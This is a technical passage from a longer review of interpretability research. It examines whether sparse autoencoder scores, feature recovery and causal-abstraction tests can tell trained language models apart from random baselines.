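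A random model predicts text about as badly as guessing, whatever a researcher does to its activations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, guessing gives an error of about 10.82. If the error is 10.83 with the original activations, 10.82 with zeros in their place, and 10.84 with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the formula gives a recovery of 200%, even though the autoencoder made the predictions slightly worse. The result is meaningless because the formula divides one tiny difference in error by another.

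*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, compares the model's altered predictions with its original predictions instead of with the real text. Its score is 1 − D_SAE/D_zero, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The score is meaningful even for a random model, because a random model also has original predictions.

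### Latents that stay on one token

Heap and colleagues suspected that random models produce simpler latents, and measured this with token entropy. For each latent, they took the passages where it was most active and added up its activation on each token in the vocabulary. If p_v is the share of the total that falls on token v, the entropy is

H = −Σ_v p_v log p_v

A latent active only on the token "papers" has an entropy of zero, while one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

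Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in the random models. The control had high entropy throughout because its latents were active on unrelated tokens. High entropy is therefore a sign of learning only if a description can also predict where the latent is active.

The published examples from Pythia-6.9B show the difference. A latent from layer 12 of the step 0 model is active on "trainers", whether the text is about people at a tennis club, medical simulators or running shoes. A latent from layer 28 of a re-randomised model is active on the letters "lat" in a newspaper's web address, in "superlativeness" and in the surname Dovlatov. In the trained model, a latent from layer 8 is active on "Development", which follows "Economic" in all three of the latent's top examples.

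Heap and colleagues also give details for two randomly chosen latents from each layer they studied in the trained Pythia-6.9B. Their entropy figures are on a different scale from the example above, but an entropy of zero still means a single token.

| Layer | Token entropy | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 and 0.05 | 0.96 and 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.10 and 0.23 | 0.99 and 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.10 and 0.06 | 0.80 and 0.96 |
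| 12 | 0.44 and 0.16 | 0.84 and 0.97 |
| 16 | 0.41 and 0.54 | 0.96 and 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.64 and 0.43 | 0.90 and 0.77 |
| 24 | 0.74 and 0.45 | 0.70 and 0.80 |
| 28 | 0.42 and 0.48 | 0.71 and 0.63 |

Sixteen latents are a small sample, but the larger sample behind the main results shows a similar pattern. In random models, latents with higher entropy had lower scores. This trend was weaker in the trained model, which, unlike the random models, also had some latents with both high entropy and high scores. An average score doesn't show these latents. It also favours random models, because latents tied to one token are the easiest to describe, and a trained model scores lower when its latents become more abstract.

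A poor description can still score well. One latent in layer 0 of the trained model is active on names such as Kreep, Kregen and Kreiger. Llama described it as words starting with "Re" that often indicate repetition or renewal, and the description scored 0.961. Presumably the letters "re" were enough to recognise the marked tokens. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* makes the related criticism that such scores mix up the quality of the description with the interpretability of the latent, and proposes measures that need no description.

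### Two possible causes

Heap and colleagues consider two explanations for why an autoencoder can break down a random network's activations into sparse parts. The input may already have a sparse structure that random layers preserve, or random layers may create such structure themselves.

The first explanation starts from superposition, the idea that a vector can represent more features than it has dimensions if only a few are active at a time. Let z be a long list of features, most of them at or near zero, and let D be a dictionary with one column per feature. The input is

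x = Dz + ε

where ε is a little normally distributed noise with covariance Σ. A layer that multiplies x by a weight matrix W gives

Wx = W(Dz + ε) = (WD)z + Wε

This has the same form as before, with dictionary WD and noise covariance WΣWᵀ. Because z is unchanged, the same features are active on the same inputs.

For example, let D have the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so that two dimensions hold three features. If only the third feature is active, with value 4, then x = (4, 4). Let W have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). The new dictionary, WD, has the columns (2, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 1), and Wx = (12, 4), which is 4 times the third column. W can be random, provided it doesn't map two features onto the same direction or shrink one until the noise hides it.

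Token embeddings are an extreme case of this, because exactly one feature is active at a time. The vector h_0 that enters a transformer is the embedding matrix times a list with a 1 for the current token and zeros elsewhere. The embeddings can be random too, as long as each token keeps the same vector. Since h_0 is carried into every later layer, this would explain why latents tied to single tokens appear even in layer 28 of a random model. It would also explain the control's low scores, because a token that gets a new vector each time has no column in the dictionary.

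The proof does not cover attention or nonlinear steps such as ReLU. To study the second explanation, Heap and colleagues generated artificial data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, about five active at a time, and passed it through a random two-layer network with a ReLU. For comparison, they did the same with normally distributed noise. They then trained autoencoders on the inputs and outputs and measured how accurately each reconstructed its data at a given level of sparsity.

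Before passing through the random network, the artificial data was much easier to reconstruct sparsely than the noise. Afterwards, the two differed little, which suggests that a random network's output is fairly sparse whatever the input. Heap and colleagues also tested GloVe word vectors, which come from a separate model trained on text. These were only slightly easier to reconstruct sparsely than noise to begin with, and both became easier after passing through the random network.

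There is some evidence for both explanations, and Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more. They probably explain different results. If a random network makes noise look sparse, that helps an autoencoder reconstruct it, but it doesn't connect the latents to the text in a way that a description could capture. The high auto-interpretability scores fit better with preserved token identity. Giving a random transformer a new random vector for every token would help settle which explanation matters more. The input would have no structure to preserve, so good reconstruction could come only from the network.

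### An earlier test on a one-layer model

Anthropic researchers had already run a similar test in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). They trained an autoencoder with 4,096 latents on the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer. They then shuffled the numbers within each of the transformer's weight matrices and trained another autoencoder on the shuffled transformer's activations. Many of the new latents were active on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others were active on arbitrary-looking parts of code or LaTeX, and the researchers could not make much sense of them. They concluded that training creates a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

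The automated scores agree with Heap and colleagues' result, although this finding seems to contradict it. Bricken and colleagues asked the language model Claude to predict each latent's activations from a description, and the latents from the shuffled model had the higher median score. This was again because more of them were tied to a single token, and even their weak activations were on that token. Among the remaining latents, those from the trained model scored higher, and those from the shuffled model scored about as low as ordinary neurons.

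A member of the team rated latents on a 14-point scale without knowing where they came from, and gave the trained model's latents higher ratings. But part of the scale measured whether a latent's effect on the model's output matched its interpretation, and a shuffled model has no sensible effects to match. The ratings therefore don't show how much more interpretable the trained model's activations themselves were.

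The latents' effects on output are the more important evidence. An autoencoder is trained only on the activations at one layer, not on what the model does with them afterwards. If a latent is active on DNA sequences and also makes the model more likely to predict DNA tokens, the match must come from the model. Claude was given a latent's description and tried to judge which tokens the latent would make more likely. Its median accuracy was 74% for the trained model and 50%, or chance, for the shuffled one. Bricken and colleagues also switched some latents off, and fixed others at a high value while the model wrote text, and the results fitted the interpretations.

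### Chess positions that no single move reveals

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, looked for latents that represent something a model has to work out. They studied two eight-layer transformers, one trained to predict moves in 16 million human chess games and the other in 20 million randomly generated Othello games. The transcripts list moves but never show the board, so a model has to combine many moves to track where the pieces are.

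A computer program can check the position exactly, which makes it possible to score latents without written descriptions. For chess, the basic properties were the 768 combinations of 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares. Karvonen and colleagues treated each latent as a yes-or-no classifier, which answers yes when the activation exceeds a chosen share of its maximum. Coverage is the average, over all properties g in a set G, of the best latent's F1 score:

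coverage = (1/|G|) · Σ_g max_i F1(latent i, g)

F1 combines how often the property is present when the latent is active with how often the latent is active when the property is present. A second measure, board reconstruction, takes the latents that correctly indicate a piece at least 95% of the time in 1,000 games and uses them to rebuild the positions in another 1,000 games.

In a blog post, *evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models*, Karvonen reports that autoencoders trained on the chess and Othello models did substantially better on both measures than autoencoders trained on the same architectures with random weights. One chess latent was active almost only when a white knight stood on f3, and the knight was always there when the latent's activation exceeded 20% of its maximum.

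The post also shows that the input alone can produce a good score. In the opening, most pieces are still on their starting squares, so a token's position in the transcript is enough to guess much of the board. An autoencoder trained on activations after the chess model's first layer, which contain very little information about the board, scored 0.52 on board reconstruction when those pieces were included. It scored 0.01 when Karvonen excluded them, as he does in the main results.

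This doesn't contradict Heap and colleagues, because the two experiments measure different things about a latent. A latent for "trainers" can get an excellent auto-interpretability score, but a latent for a single chess move isn't enough to determine where all the pieces are ten moves later. The limitation of the chess test is that researchers have to know in advance which properties to look for, which is easier in chess than in English.

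### Later comparisons

*SAEBench* repeated the comparison on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, using autoencoders with about 16,000 latents and the trained and step 0 versions of the model. It used detection scoring, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. These were the results:

| Test | What it measures | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-interpretability | How well a description predicts which passages activate a latent | Trained, slightly |
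| Sparse probing | How well a few latents identify a topic, language or profession | Trained, clearly |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting latents for gender, say, stops a classifier from using gender to guess professions | Trained, clearly |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting latents for one category harms only that category's probe | Random |
| Divergence score | How well the model's own predictions survive reconstruction | Trained, clearly |

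*SAEBench* suggests that its auto-interpretability result may differ from Heap and colleagues' partly because it used detection instead of fuzzing. That seems doubtful, since Heap and colleagues also found similar detection scores for trained and random models, including on Pythia-1B. The two results are close, and a score that only slightly favors the trained model is still a poor test of learning.

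The sparse probing result also needs some care, because the trained model had an advantage before any autoencoder was involved. Probes applied directly to the activations were 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the random one. The random model's latents did about as well as its raw activations, or worse. *SAEBench* also warns against reading much into the random model's better result on probe perturbation, because that test measures changes in accuracy and the random model's probes had less accuracy to lose.

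Autoencoders can get similar scores without finding the same latents. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M with ones trained on a randomised copy that kept the original embeddings. It found only a small similarity between them, and on average only 1% of the pairs of latents passed its filters. It attributes the remaining similarity to latents for simple features of the data, such as single tokens.

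*InterPLM* (2024) also used a random baseline, for a protein language model. It shuffled the values within each of the model's weight and bias tensors, then trained autoencoders on the shuffled model with the same range of settings as for the original, and selected and scored them in the same way. This makes the comparison fair, because autoencoders tuned only for the original model could score higher just because their settings were better.

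### When a description of a random network is correct

A sparse autoencoder can describe a random transformer correctly, which is a good reply to the claim that the method fails on such models. The step 0 model has a direction in layer 12 that responds to "trainers", and the autoencoder found it. A network with random weights still carries information about its tokens, so a description of that information can be true. Some saliency maps have a different fault, in that they barely change when an image classifier's weights are randomized. An autoencoder's latents can change a great deal with the model while their average score stays the same.

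The reply is a better defense of the autoencoder than of the conclusions people draw from the score. People who look for latents in a language model usually want to know what the model learned, and they could get a list of tokens from the vocabulary without looking at the model. The descriptions of latents in random networks are also sometimes wrong. For example, Llama described a latent active on "Stark", in Starkville and Tony Stark, as representing nouns for people or entities with authority.

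Heap and colleagues narrowed their claim between versions of the paper. In the first, from January 2025, they suggested that sparse autoencoders provide limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. In the 2026 version, they claim only that a high average score doesn't necessarily indicate interesting features, and they explicitly don't claim that the method finds nothing in trained transformers beyond what it finds in random ones. Their evidence supports the second version, since token entropy did distinguish the trained models from the random ones.

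An average also doesn't show whether any particular latent reflects learning. A latent for a single token may be important in a trained model if later layers use it to predict the next token. Bricken and colleagues switched a latent off or fixed it at a high value and watched the output. Such tests can provide evidence of this use for one latent at a time.

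## Sparse autoencoders with parts fixed at random

Heap and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders on random language models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead used a trained language model and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. The autoencoder's scores hardly dropped on some standard tests, though they should have dropped sharply if they depended on the directions an autoencoder normally learns.

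### Three restricted autoencoders

Each latent i has two vectors. The encoder vector e_i determines when the latent is active, and the decoder vector d_i is what the latent adds to the reconstruction. For an activation h,

z_i = σ(e_i·h + b_i) and ĥ = Σ_i z_i·d_i + c

where b_i and c are learned offsets and σ sets weak latents to zero. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted kinds.

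| Baseline | What stays random | What training can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Every d_i | The encoder |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Every d_i keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start | The encoder, and d_i within that limit |
| Frozen encoder | Every e_i | The decoder and the activation thresholds |

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. Each autoencoder had 73,728 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens of web text. These are the scores for BatchTopK autoencoders, which keep the strongest latents across a whole batch of tokens, with an average of 160 per token.

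| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Explained variance measures reconstruction quality. A perfect copy scores 1, and always predicting the average activation scores 0. The probing test trains a probe on only the latents whose activations differ most between two classes, such as positive and negative reviews. Guessing would score 0.5 on this test.

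The causal editing test replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". It then checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan, and whether it still gives French as the city's language. The score is the average of the two success rates.

To measure auto-interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues used detection scoring on 200 latents from each autoencoder, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Guessing would again score 0.5. Mean accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one with a soft-frozen decoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

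The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. No single baseline achieved all three scores. The frozen decoder produced the probing score, and the soft-frozen decoder produced the causal editing score. The soft-frozen decoder is the least restricted baseline, and it also came closest to the fully trained autoencoders on reconstruction and interpretability. When probing used five latents instead of one, every baseline fell further behind, as Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge.

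Korznikov and colleagues drew the frozen decoder's vectors from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's real activations, so the vectors, though random, tend to point in the directions in which those activations vary most. With directions drawn uniformly, explained variance was only 0.430.

### How much a match means

A causal edit that did nothing would never change the country and never disturb the language, so it would score 0.5. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.22 above that baseline, the one with a frozen encoder 0.14 above, and the one with a frozen decoder only 0.05 above. On layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the test barely distinguishes between the autoencoders. One frozen-decoder autoencoder failed completely, with an explained variance of zero, but still scored 0.485 for causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained autoencoder of the same type.

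*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives another reason to doubt these tests. Chanin, who helped build *SAEBench*, ran its tests five times on one autoencoder for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, changing only the test's random seed. Scores from two single runs had to differ by at least 0.035 in one-latent probing, and 0.016 in auto-interpretability, for the difference to be reliable. The frozen decoder's probing gap of 0.029 is therefore within the noise, but the other two baselines' gaps are not. Similar scores on a noisy test may mean only that the test is too imprecise to separate good autoencoders from bad ones.

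Chanin reports problems with the tests. Among four similar autoencoder designs, a different one scored best on one-latent probing for each of three training seeds. At one common setting, scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation got worse as the autoencoders trained longer. This decline also weakens the evidence from those two tests in *SAEBench*'s comparison of trained and random Pythia models.

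Even a reliable match would need careful interpretation, because the tests use different halves of the autoencoder. Auto-interpretability and probing use only the latents' activations z, which come from the encoder, and training can still adjust the encoder in both decoder baselines. These baselines' good scores on the two tests show that a latent can be active on a recognisable kind of text while its decoder vector is random or nearly so, but not that the activation pattern needs no learning. The frozen-encoder baseline tests whether the pattern must be learned, and it did worst in one-latent probing and clearly worse on interpretability.

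Korznikov and colleagues attribute the probing results to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance. This explanation can't apply to the decoder baselines, whose encoders are trained, but it is plausible for the frozen encoder. A probe can use any latent that is somewhat more active on one kind of text than on another, and such a latent is easy to find among 73,728, even though no random latent is likely to point anywhere near the concept's direction. In 2,304 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given direction, and the best of 73,728 random vectors reaches only about 0.09.

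Some latents with random encoder vectors even looked meaningful, including one that was active on the names of sports teams. This is probably due largely to the trained model, which gives similar texts similar activations, so the texts that lie furthest along a random direction may also be similar. If a baseline matches a fully trained autoencoder, a high score is not enough to validate the directions an autoencoder has learned. The match can't show that the model is irrelevant, because all three baselines use the trained model's activations. Running a frozen encoder on a random transformer as well would help to separate the model's contribution from that of the text.

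The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that autoencoders in their current state do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The revised abstract draws a narrower conclusion, that current metrics are not enough to show that features are meaningful, and offers the baselines as a protocol for future evaluations. The experiments support the narrower conclusion much better than the original one.

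### Is a cosine similarity of 0.8 random?

The strongest matches come from the soft-frozen decoder, so it matters how random its directions are. Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 after tracking another type of autoencoder, JumpReLU, during training. After 5% of the training steps, its explained variance had reached 0.80, against a final 0.86, and most decoder vectors had turned little from their random starting directions. This suggested that autoencoders might get most of their performance from small adjustments to random vectors, which researchers call lazy training.

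To show how strict the limit is, they calculate the chance that a given feature direction lies within reach of any latent. For m random vectors in n dimensions and a limit τ,

P ≤ m · exp(−n·τ²/2)

With m = 73,728, n = 2,304 and τ = 0.8, the bound is about 5 × 10⁻³¹⁶, so a soft-frozen latent will practically never point exactly along a given feature.

It can, however, point partly along any feature at all. At the limit, a decoder vector of length 1 has the form

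d = 0.8·r + 0.6·u

where r is the random start and u is any direction at right angles to r. In so many dimensions, a feature f is almost certainly close to a right angle with r. Training can then set u close to f, which gives d a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with f, some thirty times the typical value for a random vector.

Learned parts can also add up across latents, while random parts mostly cancel. If 160 equally active latents all lean towards f as far as the limit allows, their learned parts add up to a length of 0.6 × 160 = 96, but their random parts to only about 0.8 × √160 ≈ 10. This is an extreme case, since real latents would lean in many directions, but it shows that the limit still allows a lot of learning.

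"Partly trained" therefore describes this decoder better than "random" does. Its scores are evidence that the tests tolerate large errors in the decoder directions, but only weak evidence that ordinary autoencoders learn no directions of their own.

Decoder directions can keep improving long after reconstruction stops improving, so the early plateau in explained variance isn't conclusive either. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained autoencoders on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction error levelled off by epoch 20, but decoders trained from different seeds kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 epochs.

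### Recovering features that are known in advance

No one knows the true features of Gemma-2-2B, or whether it has a single correct set of them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions f_i in 100 dimensions:

x = Σ_i b_i·c_i·f_i

Here b_i is 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise, and c_i is its strength. About 20 features were active at a time. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and kept 20 active, so their settings matched the data. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with at least one decoder vector was 0.8 or higher.

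| Architecture | Recovered when all features are equally frequent | Recovered when frequencies vary |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.1% | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

TopK keeps a fixed number of latents for each input, and Matryoshka requires smaller parts of its dictionary to reconstruct the activation by themselves. With varying frequencies, the three weaker architectures explained about 71% of the variance. That seems far too good for autoencoders that missed more than 90% of the features, but most of those features were very rare. The most common appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in one in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most frequent fraction q of the features then accounts for roughly

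1 − 10^(−4.3q)

of all feature activity. For q = 0.09, this is 59%. The features that BatchTopK recovered were almost all among the most frequent, so they account for more than half of what happens in the data. TopK's 43% could account for nearly 99%.

The equal-frequency results are better evidence that good reconstruction doesn't require the right features. In that setting, BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features. The autoencoders had found other combinations of directions that approximated the activations.

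Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the training objective is the cause, because it rewards any sparse combination that rebuilds the input. This is doubtful, since TopK is also trained to minimise reconstruction error and found nearly all the features. The results may differ because each architecture's training gets stuck in a different way.

The paper dismisses the TopK result as a product of the simplified data because frozen TopK autoencoders scored about as well as trained ones on Gemma-2-2B. But it also argues that these scores can't show whether an autoencoder has learned real features. If so, similar scores can't show that TopK failed to learn them.

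The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike most concepts in language. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger test with 16,384 features, some of which are correlated or arranged in hierarchies. A feature for "golden retriever", for example, can be active only when the feature for "dog" is. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four architectures on it. With 20 active latents, TopK's average best cosine similarity with the true features was 0.64, while the others ranged from 0.31 for Matryoshka to 0.44.

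Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka the best of the five architectures they tested, which did not include TopK. The two groups measured recovery differently, and their training settings may also have differed, so a low recovery rate is not a fixed property of an architecture. Both groups agree that reconstruction is a poor guide to recovery. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, autoencoders that choose their latents one at a time reconstructed activations better by fitting the overlap between features, without learning the features themselves.

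### What changes with the random seed

Another way to look for learned directions is to train the same autoencoder twice with different random seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using the same model and the same text in the same order. They paired the latents of the two autoencoders to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

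The autoencoders shared 42% of their latents on Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of about 33,000 latents, and only 30% on Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their latents, and longer training raised it. Older ReLU autoencoders were more stable than TopK ones, and earlier studies with smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

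These figures seem to count against the idea that an autoencoder lists a model's features, but they also count against the lazy training hypothesis. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M's activations, the best match for a given vector among 33,000 random ones would have a similarity of about 0.15, so chance can't produce a 42% overlap at 0.7. Small adjustments can't easily produce it either. If two latents with unrelated random starts both turned towards the same feature as far as the soft-frozen limit allows, their similarity would be only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. For them to reach 0.7 by turning equally towards that feature, each latent's similarity with its own start would have to fall to about 0.55 or less. The shared latents had therefore probably moved well past the limit. However, Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens, 16 times as many as Korznikov and colleagues did.

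The latents that weren't shared were often interpretable too. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The latent matched with it in the other autoencoder had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders, about 35% of latents appeared in only one of them. They conclude that the latents are a pragmatically useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

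Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found a higher overlap on GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 autoencoders with about 16,000 latents each, and a latent reappeared in another autoencoder about 75% of the time on average. The smaller dictionary and a looser matching rule, which compared only decoder vectors, probably explain part of the difference. Most latents reappeared either almost always or almost never. The ones that almost never reappeared were active less often and contributed less. Removing them harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing a quarter as many stable latents.

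The unstable latents from different seeds covered much the same region of the activation space, so they were not just noise. For example, one autoencoder might divide a four-dimensional region along (1, 0, 0, 0) and the three other axes, while another uses (½, ½, ½, ½) and three vectors at right angles to it, with some signs reversed. No latent in one set has a similarity above 0.5 with any latent in the other, so none would count as shared. Yet both sets cover the same region and may fit the data equally well. A description of a latent can therefore be accurate even if the model doesn't use that latent as a unit.

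Seed dependence also complicates comparisons between models. If 70% of an autoencoder's latents change when only the seed does, a large difference between two models' dictionaries could come from the seeds rather than the models. Training two autoencoders on the same model with different seeds would show how much difference to expect from the seed alone.

Some researchers now treat agreement between seeds as a goal in itself. *Position* (2025) argues that work on autoencoders should measure and prioritise it. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replace the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input, and report near-perfect recovery of known features in 16 artificial settings. On real vision and language models, their dictionaries' agreement across seeds was 17.6% higher than the average for six kinds of autoencoder.

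However, two frozen decoders with the same random start would agree perfectly, so agreement alone is not evidence of learning. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, its widely used public collection, started from the same seed. They suspect this helps explain why another study succeeded in matching latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

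## Causal explanations found in untrained networks

A probe can find information in an activation that the network never uses. Causal methods are meant to avoid this problem, because changing information that no later layer uses should not affect the output. But researchers must choose which part of the activation to change, and they usually train a function to find it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found that if this function is flexible enough, language models with random weights can pass the causal test too.

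### Swapping one step of a computation

Causal abstraction is a formal account of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. It requires the network and the algorithm to respond in the same way when someone changes their intermediate steps. A common example is an equality task with four items, where the answer is yes if both pairs are equal or neither is:

y = ((x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4))

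One algorithm for this task checks whether the left pair is equal, does the same for the right pair, and compares the two results. To test whether a network does this, a researcher can copy the part of the activation that supposedly holds the left pair's result from one run (the source) into another (the base).

| Run | Left pair equal? | Right pair equal? | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: (3, 3) and (5, 8) | Yes | No | No |
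| Source: (2, 7) and (4, 4) | No | Yes | No |
| Base, with the left result from the source | No | No | Yes |

Both original outputs are "no", so the network can't pass this test by repeating either of them. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps that succeed.

A variable may be spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method developed by Geiger and colleagues, therefore trains an alignment map φ that turns the activation into a new list of numbers of the same length without losing information. The researcher swaps some of these numbers, applies the inverse map φ⁻¹ to get back an ordinary activation, and runs the rest of the network on it. Training adjusts φ, but not the network's weights, to make the outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible.

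In the original version, φ is a rotation, so each new number measures the activation along one direction. Suppose a layer has two neurons and φ computes their sum and their difference, ignoring scale. Then φ turns the base activation (3, 1) into (4, 2) and the source activation (0, 2) into (2, −2). Replacing the base's sum with the source's gives (2, 2), and φ⁻¹ turns this into the activation (2, 0).

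Using a rotation assumes that the network represents variables as directions, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and there is evidence that language models represent some things differently. For example, they may represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Sutter and colleagues examined what happens without the assumption.

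### A map that does the algorithm's work

They proved that any algorithm can be aligned perfectly with any network under five assumptions.

| Assumption | How plausible it is |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs are countable | True of texts and digital images, but not of arbitrary real numbers |
| Different inputs give different activations at every layer | Almost certain for transformers with random weights, by a second proof in the paper |
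| At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output | Seems to hold for language models in practice |
| The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order | Likely for large networks and most reasonable algorithms |
| The network solves the task | Usually true of the networks that researchers study |

The proof constructs φ one layer at a time. Because the inputs are countable, we can number them and have φ map each input's activation to a list of numbers, each of which is enough to identify the input. If the base is input 7 and the source is input 12, then after the swap one number in the list identifies input 12 and the others identify input 7. No real input produces this mixed list, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any unused activation. The proof chooses one from which the network produces the same output as the algorithm would for this combination.

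The map therefore carries out the algorithm. The network only has to solve the task by any method, keep its inputs distinct, and be able to produce every answer. The argument resembles Pimentel and colleagues' theorem that activations contain as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel also co-wrote this paper.

The theorem does not cover untrained networks because its proof requires the network to answer correctly on its own. Without a swap, the map φ and its inverse φ⁻¹ cancel out, leaving the network's own answer. The experiments, however, measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on runs with a swap, where the map can compensate for a network that can't solve the task. The theorem also shows only that a suitable map exists, not that training can find it.

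### What the maps found in random networks

For the equality task, Sutter and colleagues used a network with three hidden layers of 16 units, and each item was a list of four numbers. They compared linear maps with non-linear ones, which were neural networks built to be reversible. In the main comparison, the non-linear map had ten layers, more than the network it was used to explain.

On the trained network, the linear map's IIA fell substantially in the third layer, which made the separate results for the two pairs seem harder to find there. The non-linear map's IIA was nearly perfect at every layer, so this difference disappeared. When the network had random weights, the most complex map still exceeded 80% IIA, compared with about 50% for guessing.

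For one algorithm, which copies x1 and computes the rest later, IIA stayed at about 50% on the trained network with every map, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist. A non-linear map trained on only 1,000 examples reached more than 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it never exceeded 55%, even on the examples it was trained on. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the map probably lacked the capacity to fit such a complicated function.

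The language-model experiments used indirect object identification. For example, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and then says that Kristi gave something to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA to choose the answer. Each swap replaced half of the numbers φ produced.

With non-linear maps, IIA reached 100% on Pythia models with random weights, at all four sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learn the task during training. For the two smaller ones, IIA was lower after training than before.

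The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. The linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy and was close to perfect only when the model was fully trained. A researcher using the eight-layer map would conclude that the algorithm was there from the start, while one using the linear map would conclude that the model learned it. Both would be swapping activations in the same model, so the test distinguishes the trained model from the random one only when the map is restricted.

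This makes the choice of map as important as the choice of probe was in the dispute over probe complexity. Sutter and colleagues say they are inclined to trust the linear map here but cannot formally justify it. Their best evidence for linear maps comes from networks whose algorithm they knew. They used the fact that these two expressions always have the same value:

(P and Q) or (Q and R) = Q and (P or R)

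They trained some networks to hold the intermediate steps of the left-hand version in particular neurons, and others to hold those of the right-hand version. At the layer that held these steps, linear maps gave perfect IIA for the version built into the network. For the other version, linear maps gave about 0.75 in the first group and 0.65 in the second. Non-linear maps gave nearly perfect IIA for both versions.

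Linear maps can therefore pick out the right algorithm. But this experiment made this easier by putting the steps in separate neurons, and a network trained normally might store its steps in a way that no linear map can separate. The wrong version also scores well above 0.5, the score a network would get by ignoring the swap, so a moderately high IIA is weak evidence even with a linear map.

Testing generalisation is another way to distinguish the trained network from the random one. In the main language-model experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. Sutter and colleagues repeated it with different names for training and testing. Even complex maps then failed on the random 410-million-parameter model, but a non-linear map still aligned perfectly with the trained one. The map for the random model had apparently memorised how particular names appear in the activations.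 A non-linear map can therefore be informative if the test rules out such memorisation.

Testing on new inputs doesn't always reveal that a network is random, though. The equality task used random vectors as items, so its test inputs were also new, yet IIA still exceeded 80%. The map had probably learned to compare the vectors itself, which works on any input that the network's activations preserve.

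### Control tasks for causal methods

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) used a trained model instead of a random one and tested whether a method could make it follow an arbitrary rule. It adapted this idea from Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for probes.

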